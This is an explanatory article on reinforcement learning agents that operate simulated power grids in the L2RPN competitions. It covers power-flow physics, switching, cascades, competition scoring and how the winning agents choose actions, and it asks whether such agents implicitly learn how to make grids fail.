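# What reinforcement learning agents learn from running simulated power grids, and whether it includes how to make them fail

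## How do power flows respond to switching, and what is a reinforcement learning agent?

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to the regional networks that serve homes and businesses. Operators in control rooms watch the flow on every line and, when a line carries too much, change the output of generators or the way the lines connect. Since 2019 researchers have trained computer programs to do this job on simulated grids, mostly by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Much of the work grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE began that year.

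The best of these programs, or agents, now keep a small test grid supplied almost all the time, largely by switching. Switching can divert power away from a line that is close to its limit, but a poor choice can overload a line that was safe. This raises the question of whether an agent that has learned to run a grid has also learned how to make it fail.

### Why nobody can choose the path of the power

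Electricity enters the grid at generators and leaves it at loads, which on this scale are whole towns or regions. Lines meet at substations. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), written for competitors from outside the power industry, explains that the heat produced in a line grows with the square of the current. Grids transmit at 100,000 volts or more because a higher voltage moves the same power with less current. Heating is also why every line has a thermal limit. A hot conductor expands and sags, and if it sags too near the ground the current can jump across, so it is better to disconnect the line before that happens.

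A power line's loading ratio, ρ, is its flow divided by the maximum it is allowed to carry for long periods. At ρ = 0.8, a fifth of the capacity is spare, and above 1 the line is overloaded. Metal takes time to heat, so a brief overload does no harm, but a lasting one leads to the line being disconnected.

Operators cannot tell power which route to take. In the simplified linear model that engineers call DC power flow, the flow on a line between nodes i and j is

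f = b × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

where b measures how easily the line conducts and θ is the phase angle, roughly the timing of the alternating voltage at each node. Whatever enters a node must also leave it. Once generation, demand and connections are given, these equations settle the flow on every line at once. An operator who dislikes the result has to change one of the inputs.

*Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) gives a small example in which switching off a line lowers the cost of supplying a load. Three lines, identical except for their capacity, form a triangle. A cheap generator at the first node ($50 per megawatt-hour) and an expensive one at the second ($100) supply a 200 MW load at the third. The line from the first node to the third can carry 100 MW, and the other two can carry 200 MW each. Power from the cheap generator can reach the load directly or through the second node.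 The detour is twice as long, so it takes one third of the power and the direct line takes two thirds. If the cheap generator supplied the whole load, the direct line would carry 133 MW, exceeding its limit. With all lines in service, the cheapest option is therefore to run both generators at 100 MW, for $15,000 an hour. If the operator switches off the direct line, all the power takes the detour, which has enough capacity, and the cheap generator can supply the whole load for $10,000 an hour.

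Removing a line has made the grid work better. This effect is called Braess's paradox and was first noticed in road networks, where closing a road can speed up traffic. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to switching, whether by people or programs.

### One substation, four arrangements

A topology action is any change to the grid's connections. One kind, line switching, disconnects or reconnects a whole line. The other kind takes place inside a substation, where lines, generators and loads attach to conductors called busbars. A substation typically has two busbars. According to *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), electricity passes only between elements on the same busbar. However, a switch called a coupler can join the two busbars, so that the substation acts as a single node. When the coupler is open, the substation acts as two nodes,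 each with its own phase angle. Dividing the connections in this way is called bus splitting.

Suppose a substation has four lines. Lines A and B bring in 120 MW and 40 MW from separate power stations. Lines C and D, which are electrically identical, run to a load of 160 MW. C has a limit of 70 MW and D has a limit of 130 MW. While the substation is a single node, the power splits equally between the identical lines, so each carries 80 MW. This overloads C, although D has 50 MW to spare.

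There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n distinct ways to connect n elements to two busbars, according to *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power* (2021). Arrangements that differ only by swapping the two busbars count as one, and the formula excludes those that leave one element alone on a busbar. Four lines can therefore be connected in four ways.

| First busbar | Second busbar | Loading of C | Loading of D | Result |
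|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | empty | 114% | 62% | C overloaded |
| A, D | B, C | 57% | 92% | Both lines within limits |
| A, C | B, D | 171% | 31% | C far over its limit |
| A, B | C, D | 0% | 0% | Load loses its supply |

One arrangement removes the overload, one makes it much worse, and one blacks out the load immediately. Anyone who works out the table to find the first also finds the two damaging ones. A trained agent may never compute such a table, so whether anything similar holds for it is a harder question that needs evidence from later experiments.

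Line switching cannot solve this problem. Taking C out of service would leave D carrying 160 MW, or 123% of its limit, and taking D out would put C at 229% of its limit. The operator could relieve C by redispatching, which means changing how much chosen generators produce. The two stations would have to cut their combined output by 20 MW, and generators on the far side of C and D would have to be paid to make up the difference.

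The flows on A and B stay fixed in this example only because each line comes from its own power station. A real grid has many loops, so splitting one substation also shifts flows on lines some distance away. The basic effect still occurs in more realistic models. *Substation-Level Grid Topology Optimization Using Bus Splitting* (2020) reports that, on a standard test grid with 14 substations, a single split relieves a congested line by putting a generator and a load on separate busbars.

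### How one failure leads to another

Suppose nobody acts on the overload in the first row of the table. C stays at 114% until protection equipment disconnects it. The full 160 MW then moves to D, which reaches 123% and also disconnects, so the load loses power. An initial overload of 10 MW has led to the loss of 160 MW. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one line overloads others and they disconnect as well.

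Operators guard against cascades with a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits both now and after the loss of any single element. The substation in the example fails this test in every arrangement, including the good one. If D disconnects while it shares a busbar with A, the larger power station has no path to the load, and only 40 MW gets through. Bus splitting often removes an overload by removing an alternative route, and a controller that checks only present loadings will not detect this loss. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) point out in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that the basic rules of the competitions do not require N-1 security. Some editions did add an opponent that cuts lines.

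In November 2006, a German operator took a line out of service earlier than planned and later changed the connections in a substation to ease a heavily loaded line. Staff expected the current to fall, but it rose. The *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2006) from UCTE, then the association of European transmission operators, found that the operator had relied on empirical judgement and had not checked either step by numerical simulation. The grid was no longer N-1 secure, meaning it could not reliably withstand the loss of any single component. One line was so close to its protection setting that a fairly small change in flow set off the cascade, according to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. The continental grid broke into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

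A cascade of failures began on 8 January 2021 when a busbar coupler disconnected under overload. Its flow moved to nearby transformers and then to a neighbouring line, which also disconnected. More lines disconnected within 20 seconds, splitting the continental European grid in two (ENTSO-E, *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*, 2021). The local operator's grid model had represented the two busbars it connected as one node, so automatic security checks could not include the loss of the coupler. Operators reconnected the two halves of the grid in about an hour, without major loss of supply. Rajaei and Cremer note in *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies* (2026) that moving one line to the other busbar beforehand would have relieved the coupler and prevented the cascade.

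Cascades can also start without overloaded lines. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* traces the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to faults in voltage control and protection settings, among other causes. The simulators used in the competitions control voltage and balance supply and demand for the agent, so agents trained in them learn about overloads and disconnections but have little occasion to learn about failures like the Iberian one.

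### Cheap to carry out, hard to choose

Kelly and colleagues rank an operator's remedies from cheapest to most expensive: line switching, splitting or coupling busbars, redispatching, and finally disconnecting customers. Redispatching costs money because the market has already selected the cheapest generators, so any other choice costs more. Switching is cheaper because it uses equipment already in place. According to Han and colleagues, a modern circuit breaker can often survive tens of thousands of operations.

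On a congested 118-node test grid, Han and colleagues found that switching off one well-chosen line cut generation costs by 6.3%, and switching off five cut them by 13%. With no cap on the number of lines, the best solution switched off 42 and saved 18.7%, though they warn that so many disconnections could compromise security.

Topology actions may also be more effective than redispatching, as well as cheaper. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained the same learning algorithm twice on the 14-substation grid, in scenarios of 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. On average, the version that could only redispatch kept the grid running for 20.7% of the steps, and the version that could only change the topology kept it running for 40.3%, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. I would be cautious about the exact gap, because choosing from a list of switches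 and setting continuous generator outputs are different learning problems, and one may be easier for that algorithm.

The number of possible configurations makes the problem difficult. Even the 14-substation grid has 20 lines, each on or off, and 56 line ends, generators and loads, each on one of two busbars. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) counts 2²⁰ combinations for the lines and 2⁵⁶ for the busbars. Stricter counts are smaller but still large. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) allows 112 configurations of single substations, which combine into more than 23 million topologies. Han and colleagues cite a count of 3.9 × 10¹¹, of which 3.3 × 10⁵ remain under N-1 security.

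An agent that may change only one substation at a time has far fewer actions to choose from. Zetto and colleagues count 405 single actions on this grid, or 203 once they remove duplicates. A computer can try all 203 in turn, but there are about 70 trillion possible sequences of six actions. Checking N-1 security multiplies the work, since each candidate needs a new flow calculation for every element that might fail.

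Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014), in *The Complexity of DC-Switching Problems*, proved that choosing which lines to switch is NP-complete even in the linear flow model, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as grids grow. They also showed that no fast method can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the best one, on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. *A Cycle-Based Formulation and Valid Inequalities for DC Power Transmission Problems* (2014) shows that the problem stays hard with a single generator and a single load.

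These results concern worst cases, and they apply to neural networks as much as to any other method. They do not rule out good answers on real grids. Marot and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing solver could handle bus splitting. By 2026, Rajaei and Cremer could handle a test system of 1,354 nodes by using one calculation to set the generators and separate, parallel calculations to arrange each substation. The case for reinforcement learning therefore depends more on speed and on handling decisions over time than on the problem being impossible for other methods. Van der Sar and colleagues observe that many optimisation methods treat the grid as a single snapshot, whereas an operator makes a series of decisions, each of which limits the next.

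### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is designed for making a series of decisions. The parts of its standard model, the Markov decision process, map onto a power grid as follows.

- The state s is a snapshot of the grid: its connections, line flows, generation and demand.
- An action a is something the agent can do, such as splitting a substation, switching a line, redispatching or leaving everything alone.
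- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. On a grid it combines the physics of the flows with changes in demand and weather.
- The reward r(s, a) is a number that the designers choose. It might be 1 for every step on which the grid stays up, or it might grow with the spare capacity on the lines.

The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In nearly all recent work, the policy is a neural network or derives from one. Training aims to maximise the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

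Two quantities measure how good a situation is. The state value Vπ(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes a first, whatever π would have recommended, and follows π from then on. The two are linked:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × Qπ(s, a)

Qπ(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ × Vπ(s′) ]

Here E stands for the average over possible next states. Putting the first equation into the second gives the recursive formula for Q:

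Qπ(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ × Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) × Qπ(s′, a′) ]

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what the policy does next. For the best possible policy, the sum over next actions becomes a maximum:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ × maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

In the four-line substation, suppose the reward is 1 for each step on which the load is fully supplied, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that protection disconnects a line after two steps of overload, demand stays constant, and the policy is to do nothing after the first action. Joining A to D and B to C keeps the load supplied indefinitely, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If the substation stays merged, C disconnects after two steps and D after two more, so the load is supplied for four steps, which is worth 3.44. Joining A to C keeps it supplied for two steps, which is worth 1.9. Joining A to B cuts the load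 off at once and is worth 0.

These values depend heavily on the policy that follows, so a low value marks an action as harmful given what the agent can and will do afterwards. If the agent could rearrange the substation at the next step, and knew how, joining A to C would also have a value of 10, because the agent would correct the mistake before C disconnected. Only the action that causes an immediate blackout would keep its low value. The first competition prevented such quick corrections by imposing a recovery time of three steps after each action, which brings the value of joining A to C back down to 1.9.

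No one hands the agent these numbers. It has to estimate them from experience, and the simplest method is to nudge an old estimate towards what has just happened:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [ r + γ × V(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the nudge. Q-learning methods apply the same idea to action values, then choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is common in this field, adjust the policy directly to make actions that led to higher rewards more probable. Actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value estimate together.

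### Planning ahead and reacting

Agents also differ in how they choose actions. A reactive agent feeds the current state into its neural network, which outputs an action. This is fast, and whatever the agent has learned about consequences is implicit in the network's weights. A planning agent tests actions in a model of the grid, usually the simulator itself, to see their consequences before choosing one.

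The simplest planner looks one step ahead. Marot and colleagues tested a greedy agent that did this by simulating every available action and taking the one with the best immediate result. It would easily solve the four-line substation, but over whole scenarios it tended to get stuck in poor configurations, because an action that helps now can rule out better ones later.

A more capable planner evaluates sequences of actions. AlphaZero, a method first developed for board games, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and searches mostly along the promising branches. Zetto and colleagues adapted it to the 14-substation grid and compared it with a strong reactive agent based on PPO. Their best planner kept the grid running for 98.43% of the steps, while the reactive agent kept it running for 91.80%.

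Most of that gap appeared only after Zetto and colleagues gave the planner a simple reward for survival. With the reward function of an earlier AlphaZero grid agent, it had reached 92.83%, barely ahead of the reactive agent. The planner also needed about 40 million training steps, while the reactive agent needed roughly 100,000.

In practice, many agents classed as reactive also test a shortlist of actions in simulation before choosing one. Grid2Op, RTE's open-source software that presents a simulated grid as a step-by-step decision problem, lets them do this. Part of their competence therefore comes from the simulator rather than from what they have learned.

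## What did the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions ask agents to do?

Grid2Op's rules determine which mistakes an agent can make and the consequences of each. RTE wrote the rules for its competitions and changed them between editions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which edition it comes from.

### Why a grid operator organised a game

Marot and colleagues set out RTE's reasons in 2019. Wind and solar output was hard to predict. Electricity consumption had stopped growing, and so had the revenue that pays for new lines, which the public often opposed anyway. Operators would therefore have to run the existing grid closer to its limits, and switching was a cheap way to do this that they had only partly used.

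Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, suggest that reinforcement learning had remained a niche in power systems because there was no large benchmark or widely used software. They hoped the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions would do for grid control what ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images, had done for computer vision. The organisers' website, L2RPN's *Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, credits the format to Learning to Run, a 2017 Stanford challenge in which agents had to make a simulated human body run without falling over.

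Entrants trained their agents on their own computers and submitted the code, which the organisers ran on scenarios the entrants had never seen. For the NeurIPS 2020 edition, entrants received hundreds of years of simulated demand, generation and maintenance schedules to train on. Blackouts on the training grid used up only computing time, so an agent could cause as many as its designer liked.

### One step of the game

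Each scenario consists of five-minute steps. A step goes roughly as follows.

1. Grid2Op updates demand, generation and planned outages. In some editions an opponent may also cut a line.
2. The agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, the output and demand at every node, the current connections and how long each disconnected line has been out.
3. The agent may test possible actions in simulation.
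4. The agent submits an action or does nothing, and Grid2Op checks that the action is legal.
5. Grid2Op calculates the new flows and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long.

The calculation in the last step uses the full alternating-current equations, which are non-linear, unlike the simplified DC model.

By default, an agent can rearrange one substation and switch one line per step, according to van der Sar and colleagues. From the NeurIPS 2020 competition onward, agents could also redispatch generators. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) added the options to curtail wind and solar output and to charge or discharge batteries.

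The recovery time after each action applies to both lines and substations. An agent that used the obvious substation for a small improvement might therefore be unable to use it again when a serious overload appeared. In 2019, protection disconnected an overloaded line after two steps, or ten minutes. A line that has gone out through a failure or an overload must stay out for a few hours.

The simulation function starts from the grid's current state. It cannot predict future line failures, and future demand and generation are uncertain, so an action that looks safe in simulation may still turn out badly. Like the table for the four-line substation, it covers harmful actions as well as helpful ones. The top ten teams on both tracks of the NeurIPS 2020 competition all used the function.

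Agents had to use it sparingly because the organisers of that edition limited each agent's running time to 30 minutes. An agent that survived all 24 hidden test weeks had 48,384 steps to complete, with an average of 37 milliseconds for each. It could save time by doing nothing while the grid was quiet. But with more than 70,000 discrete actions available, along with continuous changes to generator output in 40 dimensions, it could not try every action whenever a line came close to its limit.

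A scenario ends early, with a "game over", as soon as any demand goes unserved, even at a single substation. Van der Sar and colleagues write that isolating a generator or splitting the grid into separate parts also ends it.

### What a score means

At NeurIPS 2020, each agent faced 24 test scenarios, each lasting a week, or 2,016 steps. For each scenario, the organisers converted the total cost of running the grid to a scale with four fixed points: −100 for a blackout at the start, 0 for matching an agent that does nothing, 80 for finishing the week, and 100 for finishing it while cutting operating costs by 20%. The final score was the average over the 24 scenarios.

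Marot and colleagues found in 2019 that the grid's standard arrangement withstood most conditions, and that an agent that left it alone did much better than one that switched at random. An agent that scores 0 has therefore done no net harm, and one with a negative score would have done better to leave the grid alone.

Suppose that in one scenario the do-nothing agent blacks out after 504 steps, a quarter of the week. Suppose also that demand and prices are constant, that each step of unserved demand costs 1 unit, and that the energy lost as heat in the lines costs 0.02 units per step. A second agent uses only free switching actions and lasts 1,260 steps. It pays 25 units for losses and 756 for the unserved remainder of the week, or 781 in total. The do-nothing agent pays 1,522, and an agent that finishes the week pays 40. If the score rises in a straight line between the fixed points, the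 second agent earns

80 × (1,522 − 781) / (1,522 − 40) = 40

| Agent | Steps survived | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | 0 | 2,016 | −100 |
| Does nothing | 504 | 1,522 | 0 |
| Second agent | 1,260 | 781 | 40 |
| Finishes the week | 2,016 | 40 | 80 |
| Finishes with operating costs 20% lower | 2,016 | 32 | 100 |

In this example, the last 20 points depend on saving 8 units, while the first 80 correspond to almost 1,500. If savings had no separate part of the scale, they would hardly have affected the ranking. The scale also penalizes early blackouts heavily. An agent loses about 0.2 points for each step it falls short of the do-nothing agent and gains about 0.05 for each step it lasts beyond it. Across the 24 weeks, a single immediate blackout cancels the points from one and a quarter finished weeks.

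The best score at NeurIPS 2020 was 59.26. An agent could earn about that much by finishing 18 weeks at 80 points each and doing no better than the do-nothing agent in the other six, though many other combinations give the same average. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* gives a more direct example of a score around 60. It reports an overall score of 61.33 for an agent that completed 150 of 208 weeks and ended the other 58 in a game over, though the 2023 edition scored agents somewhat differently.

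The 2019 competition scored agents differently. At each step, an agent earned 1 − ρ² for every line within its limit, where ρ is the line's loading ratio. Reducing a line's load from 90% to 80% of its capacity raised the score by 0.17, while reducing it from 30% to 20% raised the score by only 0.05. A game over reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero. Agents therefore had a reason to keep spare capacity on busy lines even when nothing was about to go wrong.

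### From 14 substations to 118

Most editions are named after the AI conferences that hosted them. All used standard synthetic test grids or parts of them. A dash in the table marks an edition for which van der Sar and colleagues' survey gives the winner but no score.

| Edition | Substations | New difficulty | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCNN 2019 | 14 | Switching over many steps | Lan and colleagues | Separate scale |
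| WCCI 2020 | 36 | Larger grid, planned maintenance | Yoon and colleagues | – |
| NeurIPS 2020, robustness | 36 | An opponent that cuts lines | Baidu | 59.26 |
| NeurIPS 2020, adaptability | 118 | Unfamiliar mixes of generation | Baidu | 51.06 |
| ICAPS 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Wang and colleagues | – |
| WCCI 2022 | 118 | Nearly carbon-free generation, batteries | Dorfer and colleagues | – |
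| Delft 2023 | 118 | Repeat of the 2022 environment | BYZ-UCSC | 58.98 |
| Paris region 2023 | 118 | Three control zones, alerts, a second simulator | Artelys (top of leaderboard) | 64.96 |

The scores do not measure progress from year to year, because the grids, the test weeks and sometimes the scoring changed as well.

A hundred people signed up for the first competition, and about 15 submitted regularly. Serré and colleagues name Lan and colleagues as the winners, while van der Sar and colleagues also list a second winning team, Matavalam and colleagues. The organisers chose a small grid and left out line failures and maintenance so that most of its problems would have solutions. They had to invent the line capacities because the standard 14-substation grid doesn't include any. Only two routes connected the grid's two halves, and no switching could have helped if both had been overloaded,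 so the organisers mostly tightened the limits along one of them. They therefore partly created the grid's weak points, which matters for any later claim that an agent discovered them.

The first competition of 2020 moved to about a third of the 118-substation grid. This section had 59 lines, and agents could choose from about 65,000 actions, according to van der Sar and colleagues. Agents also had to plan around maintenance, which took lines out of service on known dates.

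The NeurIPS 2020 competition attracted more than 300 participants and had two tracks. On the robustness track, an opponent with fixed rules cut heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, the share of renewable generation varied. Entrants trained their agents on five mixes, from 10% to 30% renewable. The test used other mixes within that range, which are easier to handle than mixes outside it.

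Baidu's team, which had no background in the power industry, won the robustness track by more than 12 points and the adaptability track by less than 2. About 15 participants on the robustness track beat the 25 points scored by a rule-based expert system that RTE supplied for comparison, but only about half as many did on the adaptability track. Marot and colleagues suggest in their 2021 retrospective that the smaller robustness grid took less computing power to train on. If so, the lower adaptability scores reflect the larger grid as well as the unfamiliar power generation, and we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

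The 2021 competition reused the 36-substation grid and let agents raise a limited number of alarms when they expected to fail. The 2022 competition modelled a grid for 2050, with 186 lines, 62 generators and 7 batteries, where fossil fuels supplied less than 3% of the electricity. The winning entry, from the company enliteAI, used a version of AlphaZero. The Apogee project, which lists the organisers' publications, also names it as the winner.

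### Two competitions in 2023

Two separate competitions ran the following year, though some accounts treat them as one. Delft University of Technology organised the first with help from RTE. The competition's official CodaLab page, *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), lists a warm-up phase starting in June and a main phase starting in July. The organisers' slides, TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), list 12 teams and 410 submissions. BYZ-UCSC, a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, won with 58.98 points, ahead of ACT SMART with 54.44 and HybridAgent with 42.44.

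The Paris region ran the other competition with RTE. Its much larger prize was a grant of up to €500,000 towards a research project with RTE, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023). The grid again had 118 substations, but the agent could now act in three zones at once. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) puts the number of single-substation actions at about 75,000. If each zone had a third of them, there would be about 16 trillion ways to choose one action in every zone.

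Van der Sar and colleagues cite the Delft competition for 2023 but name La Javaness as the winner and Artelys as the runner-up, two companies that competed in the Paris-region edition. Artelys reports that it came first on the final leaderboard with 64.96 points, followed by two unnamed contenders with 64.11 and 60.82. The scores of La Javaness's agent match those of the third-placed contender, but La Javaness has also described its agent as the winner. Both companies may have a fair claim, because the region was awarding a grant and may have considered more than the leaderboard, though this explanation is an inference.

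The total combined a score for the cost of operation and blackouts, a score for curtailing little renewable energy, and an assistance score based on alerts. An agent was supposed to raise an alert when it predicted that it could not cope with a line failure in the next hour. The better an agent controlled the grid, the fewer alerts it would need to raise, and a perfect one would need none. The published figures fit weights of 60%, 15% and 25%, so it is possible to calculate the ranking without the alerts.

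| Agent | Operation | Renewables | Assistance | Total | Total without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 66.24 |
| Second contender | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.16 |
| Third contender | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.58 |

Artelys came first because its agent was better at predicting its own failures. The runner-up's agent ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable energy. The agents therefore ranked differently on running the grid than on predicting blackouts, though with only three agents this is weak evidence.

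Artelys also entered a separate track that moved agents to a more realistic simulator. Its score, excluding assistance, fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after further training.

No control competition appears to have followed. The organisers' website lists none after 2022, but this is weak evidence because the site also omits both 2023 editions. A contest on a related problem reused the Paris-region grid, but entrants built fast substitutes for the simulator and did not have to control the grid. IRT SystemX's *PowerGrid Dataset* describes the aim as making grid simulations several orders of magnitude faster, and *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) reviews the outcome.

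### What the game leaves out

Agents cannot shed load, which means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid, as operators do as a last resort. In the game, losing a single load ends the scenario, and the blackout cost is then based on all the electricity left to supply that week. An agent that cuts off one small town therefore fares as badly as one that blacks out the whole grid at the same moment. When a paper reports a blackout, whether or not an attacker caused it, the immediate loss may have been small.

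The simulator controls voltage and balances supply and demand for the agent. In 2019, however, the agent scored nothing for a step if a voltage problem stopped the power flow calculation from reaching a solution. It could learn from this only to avoid the switching that had led to the problem.

The five-minute step also means that agents cannot interrupt a cascade as fast as the European one of January 2021. They can only prevent such a cascade or deal with its aftermath.

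Scoring by survival also gives agents little reward for keeping lines well below capacity. If two agents both finish a week, one with its busiest line at 99% of capacity throughout and the other with every line below 70%, the second would probably have scored higher under the 2019 rules. Under the 2020 rules, their scores would differ only because of operating costs, even though the first agent's grid might not survive the loss of a single line. Heavier currents waste more energy as heat, so the 2020 score slightly rewards spreading the flows, but it has no term for the damage that a failure would do.

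An opponent changes this to some extent, because an agent that runs the grid close to its limits will sometimes lose a line and then fail the week's scenario. But the agent still learns about danger only from the lines the opponent cuts. Entrants could make up for this in training because the organisers let them design their own rewards. For example, they could reward spare capacity or penalise arrangements that would fail after the loss of a line. Two agents with the same competition score may therefore have learned very different things about what makes the grid fail.

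## How do the successful agents choose their actions?

Most successful agents do nothing most of the time. They act when a line comes close to its limit, and even then the neural network rarely makes the whole decision. Fixed rules determine when it may act, it can only propose actions from a list drawn up beforehand, and most winning agents use a simulation to choose which proposal to carry out.

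### One decision from start to finish

At the four-line substation from earlier, lines A and B still bring in three quarters and one quarter of the power, and C and D still have limits of 70 MW and 130 MW, but the load now varies over the day. A typical winner would handle this as follows.

1. In the afternoon the load is 110 MW. C and D carry 55 MW each, so the highest loading ratio is 0.79. The agent has an activation threshold of 0.95, meaning that it considers switching only above that loading, so it does nothing.
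2. In the evening the load reaches 136 MW and C's loading rises to 0.97. The agent first checks whether it can reconnect any line that is out of service. Here there are none.
3. The neural network takes in the state of the grid and ranks the actions on a shortened list.
4. The agent simulates the top candidates. Joining A to D and B to C would bring the highest loading down to 0.78. Joining A to C would put C at 1.46, and joining A to B would black out the load.
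5. The agent carries out the best candidate, joining A to D and B to C.
6. At night the load falls to 60 MW and the highest loading to 0.35. The agent returns the substation to its reference topology, in which all elements share one busbar.

The last step raises the highest loading from 0.35 to 0.43, but either C or D could now carry the whole 60 MW alone. While the substation was split, losing D would have cut off the larger power station. The enliteAI team that won in 2022 found the reference topology resilient and a good starting point for handling the next overload (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*). Their agent's shortened list of actions did not always include those needed to return to the reference topology, so they used a fixed rule for that.

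Activation thresholds range from 0.6 to 1.0 and average 0.93 among the agents that van der Sar and colleagues surveyed. Some agents first simulate doing nothing and act only if the loading predicted for the next step is too high. Designers also try to stop agents from switching back and forth. The 2022 winner's code enforces a minimum time between returns to the reference topology, and another agent returns to it only between three and six in the morning, when the grid tends to be more stable.

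These rules affect what the network can learn. An agent that does not act during calm periods trains almost entirely on stressed grids, so it has little chance to learn which actions would endanger an unstressed grid.

### Shortening the list

The 36-substation grid has 66,810 possible actions that each rearrange a single substation. A neural network learns poorly with so many options, so nearly all teams shorten the list before training.

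The mildest reduction drops mirror images and any arrangement that leaves a generator or load on a busbar with no line. For a substation with n elements, m of which are not lines, this leaves

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

arrangements. A stricter filter also requires at least two lines on every busbar in use, so that losing one line does not isolate it. On the 14-substation grid the stricter filter cuts the list from 178 actions to 73. On larger grids it hardly helps, because most arrangements belong to a few big hubs where almost any split leaves two lines on each side. A hub with 12 lines and 4 other elements has 32,753 arrangements, and 32,561 of them pass. For the whole 36-substation grid, nearly 99% pass.

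Most teams working on the larger grids therefore shorten the list by running a greedy agent, which looks only one step ahead, through many scenarios and keeping the actions it picks most often. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the resulting lists usually hold 0.3% to 1.6% of the possible actions on the 36-substation grid and 0.4% to 2.8% on the 118-substation grid.

A weakness of this method, as the survey points out, is that it tends to drop actions that help only as the first of a pair, because they seldom look best by themselves. It also removes most of the actions that are simply bad before the network has trained on any of them. The remaining actions can still do damage in the wrong circumstances, but training never compares them with the worst switches the grid allows.

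The five agents below differ in how they use their lists. The figures for list size and threshold come from the survey.

| Agent | Edition | Training | Actions available | Activation threshold | Simulates candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | IJCNN 2019 | Imitation, then Q-learning | 251 | 0.885 | Yes |
| Yoon and colleagues | WCCI 2020 | Actor-critic | 66,674 | 0.9 | No |
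| Baidu | NeurIPS 2020, robustness | Evolution | 732 | 1.0 (predicted) | Yes |
| Huawei | NeurIPS 2020, robustness | Imitation, then PPO | 208 | 0.999 | Yes |
| enliteAI | WCCI 2022 | Tree search | 2,000 | 0.98 | Yes |

### Learning what an action is worth

Lan and colleagues describe their 2019 winner in *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (2019). Its network began with imitation learning, which means that it learned to copy example decisions before trying any of its own. It then learned action values with a dueling Q-network. Such a network estimates two things separately, the value of the situation and the advantage of each action, and combines them:

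Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

In the four-line substation, the four arrangements had values of 10, 3.44, 1.9 and 0. Their average is about 3.8, so the good split has an advantage of 6.2 and the arrangement that causes the blackout has an advantage of −3.8. Separating the average from the advantages is useful because heavy demand lowers the value of every action alike, and the network can learn that once rather than separately for each action.

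A Q-learning agent normally explores by taking a random action now and then. On a power grid, that wastes a lot of training on blackouts. Lan and colleagues instead had their agent simulate the actions with the highest estimated values and take the one that did best in simulation, both during and after training. The training also replayed the experiences where the agent's estimates had been most wrong. The resulting agent ran the 14-substation grid for up to a month without help.

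A Q-network assigns a value to every action on its list, so anyone could sort the list to find the actions with the lowest values. But those estimates rest on much less evidence than the highest ones, because guided exploration concentrates experience on promising actions, and the agent doesn't need them to be accurate to do its job.

The other winning team of 2019, Matavalam and colleagues, built an agent that chose actions without simulating them beforehand. They first trained its network on a grid whose overloaded lines never disconnected, then tightened the limits in stages.

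In 2020 Yoon and colleagues, from the South Korean university KAIST, found a way to keep almost the whole list. Their agent values the afterstate, which is the grid right after the agent has switched something and before demand and generation change, so different actions that lead to the same arrangement share one value. The network can also specify an arrangement element by element, which takes 15 outputs for the hub with 16 elements. An ordinary network, with a separate output for every possible arrangement, would need 32,753. The agent then uses a fixed rule to choose which substation to change first.

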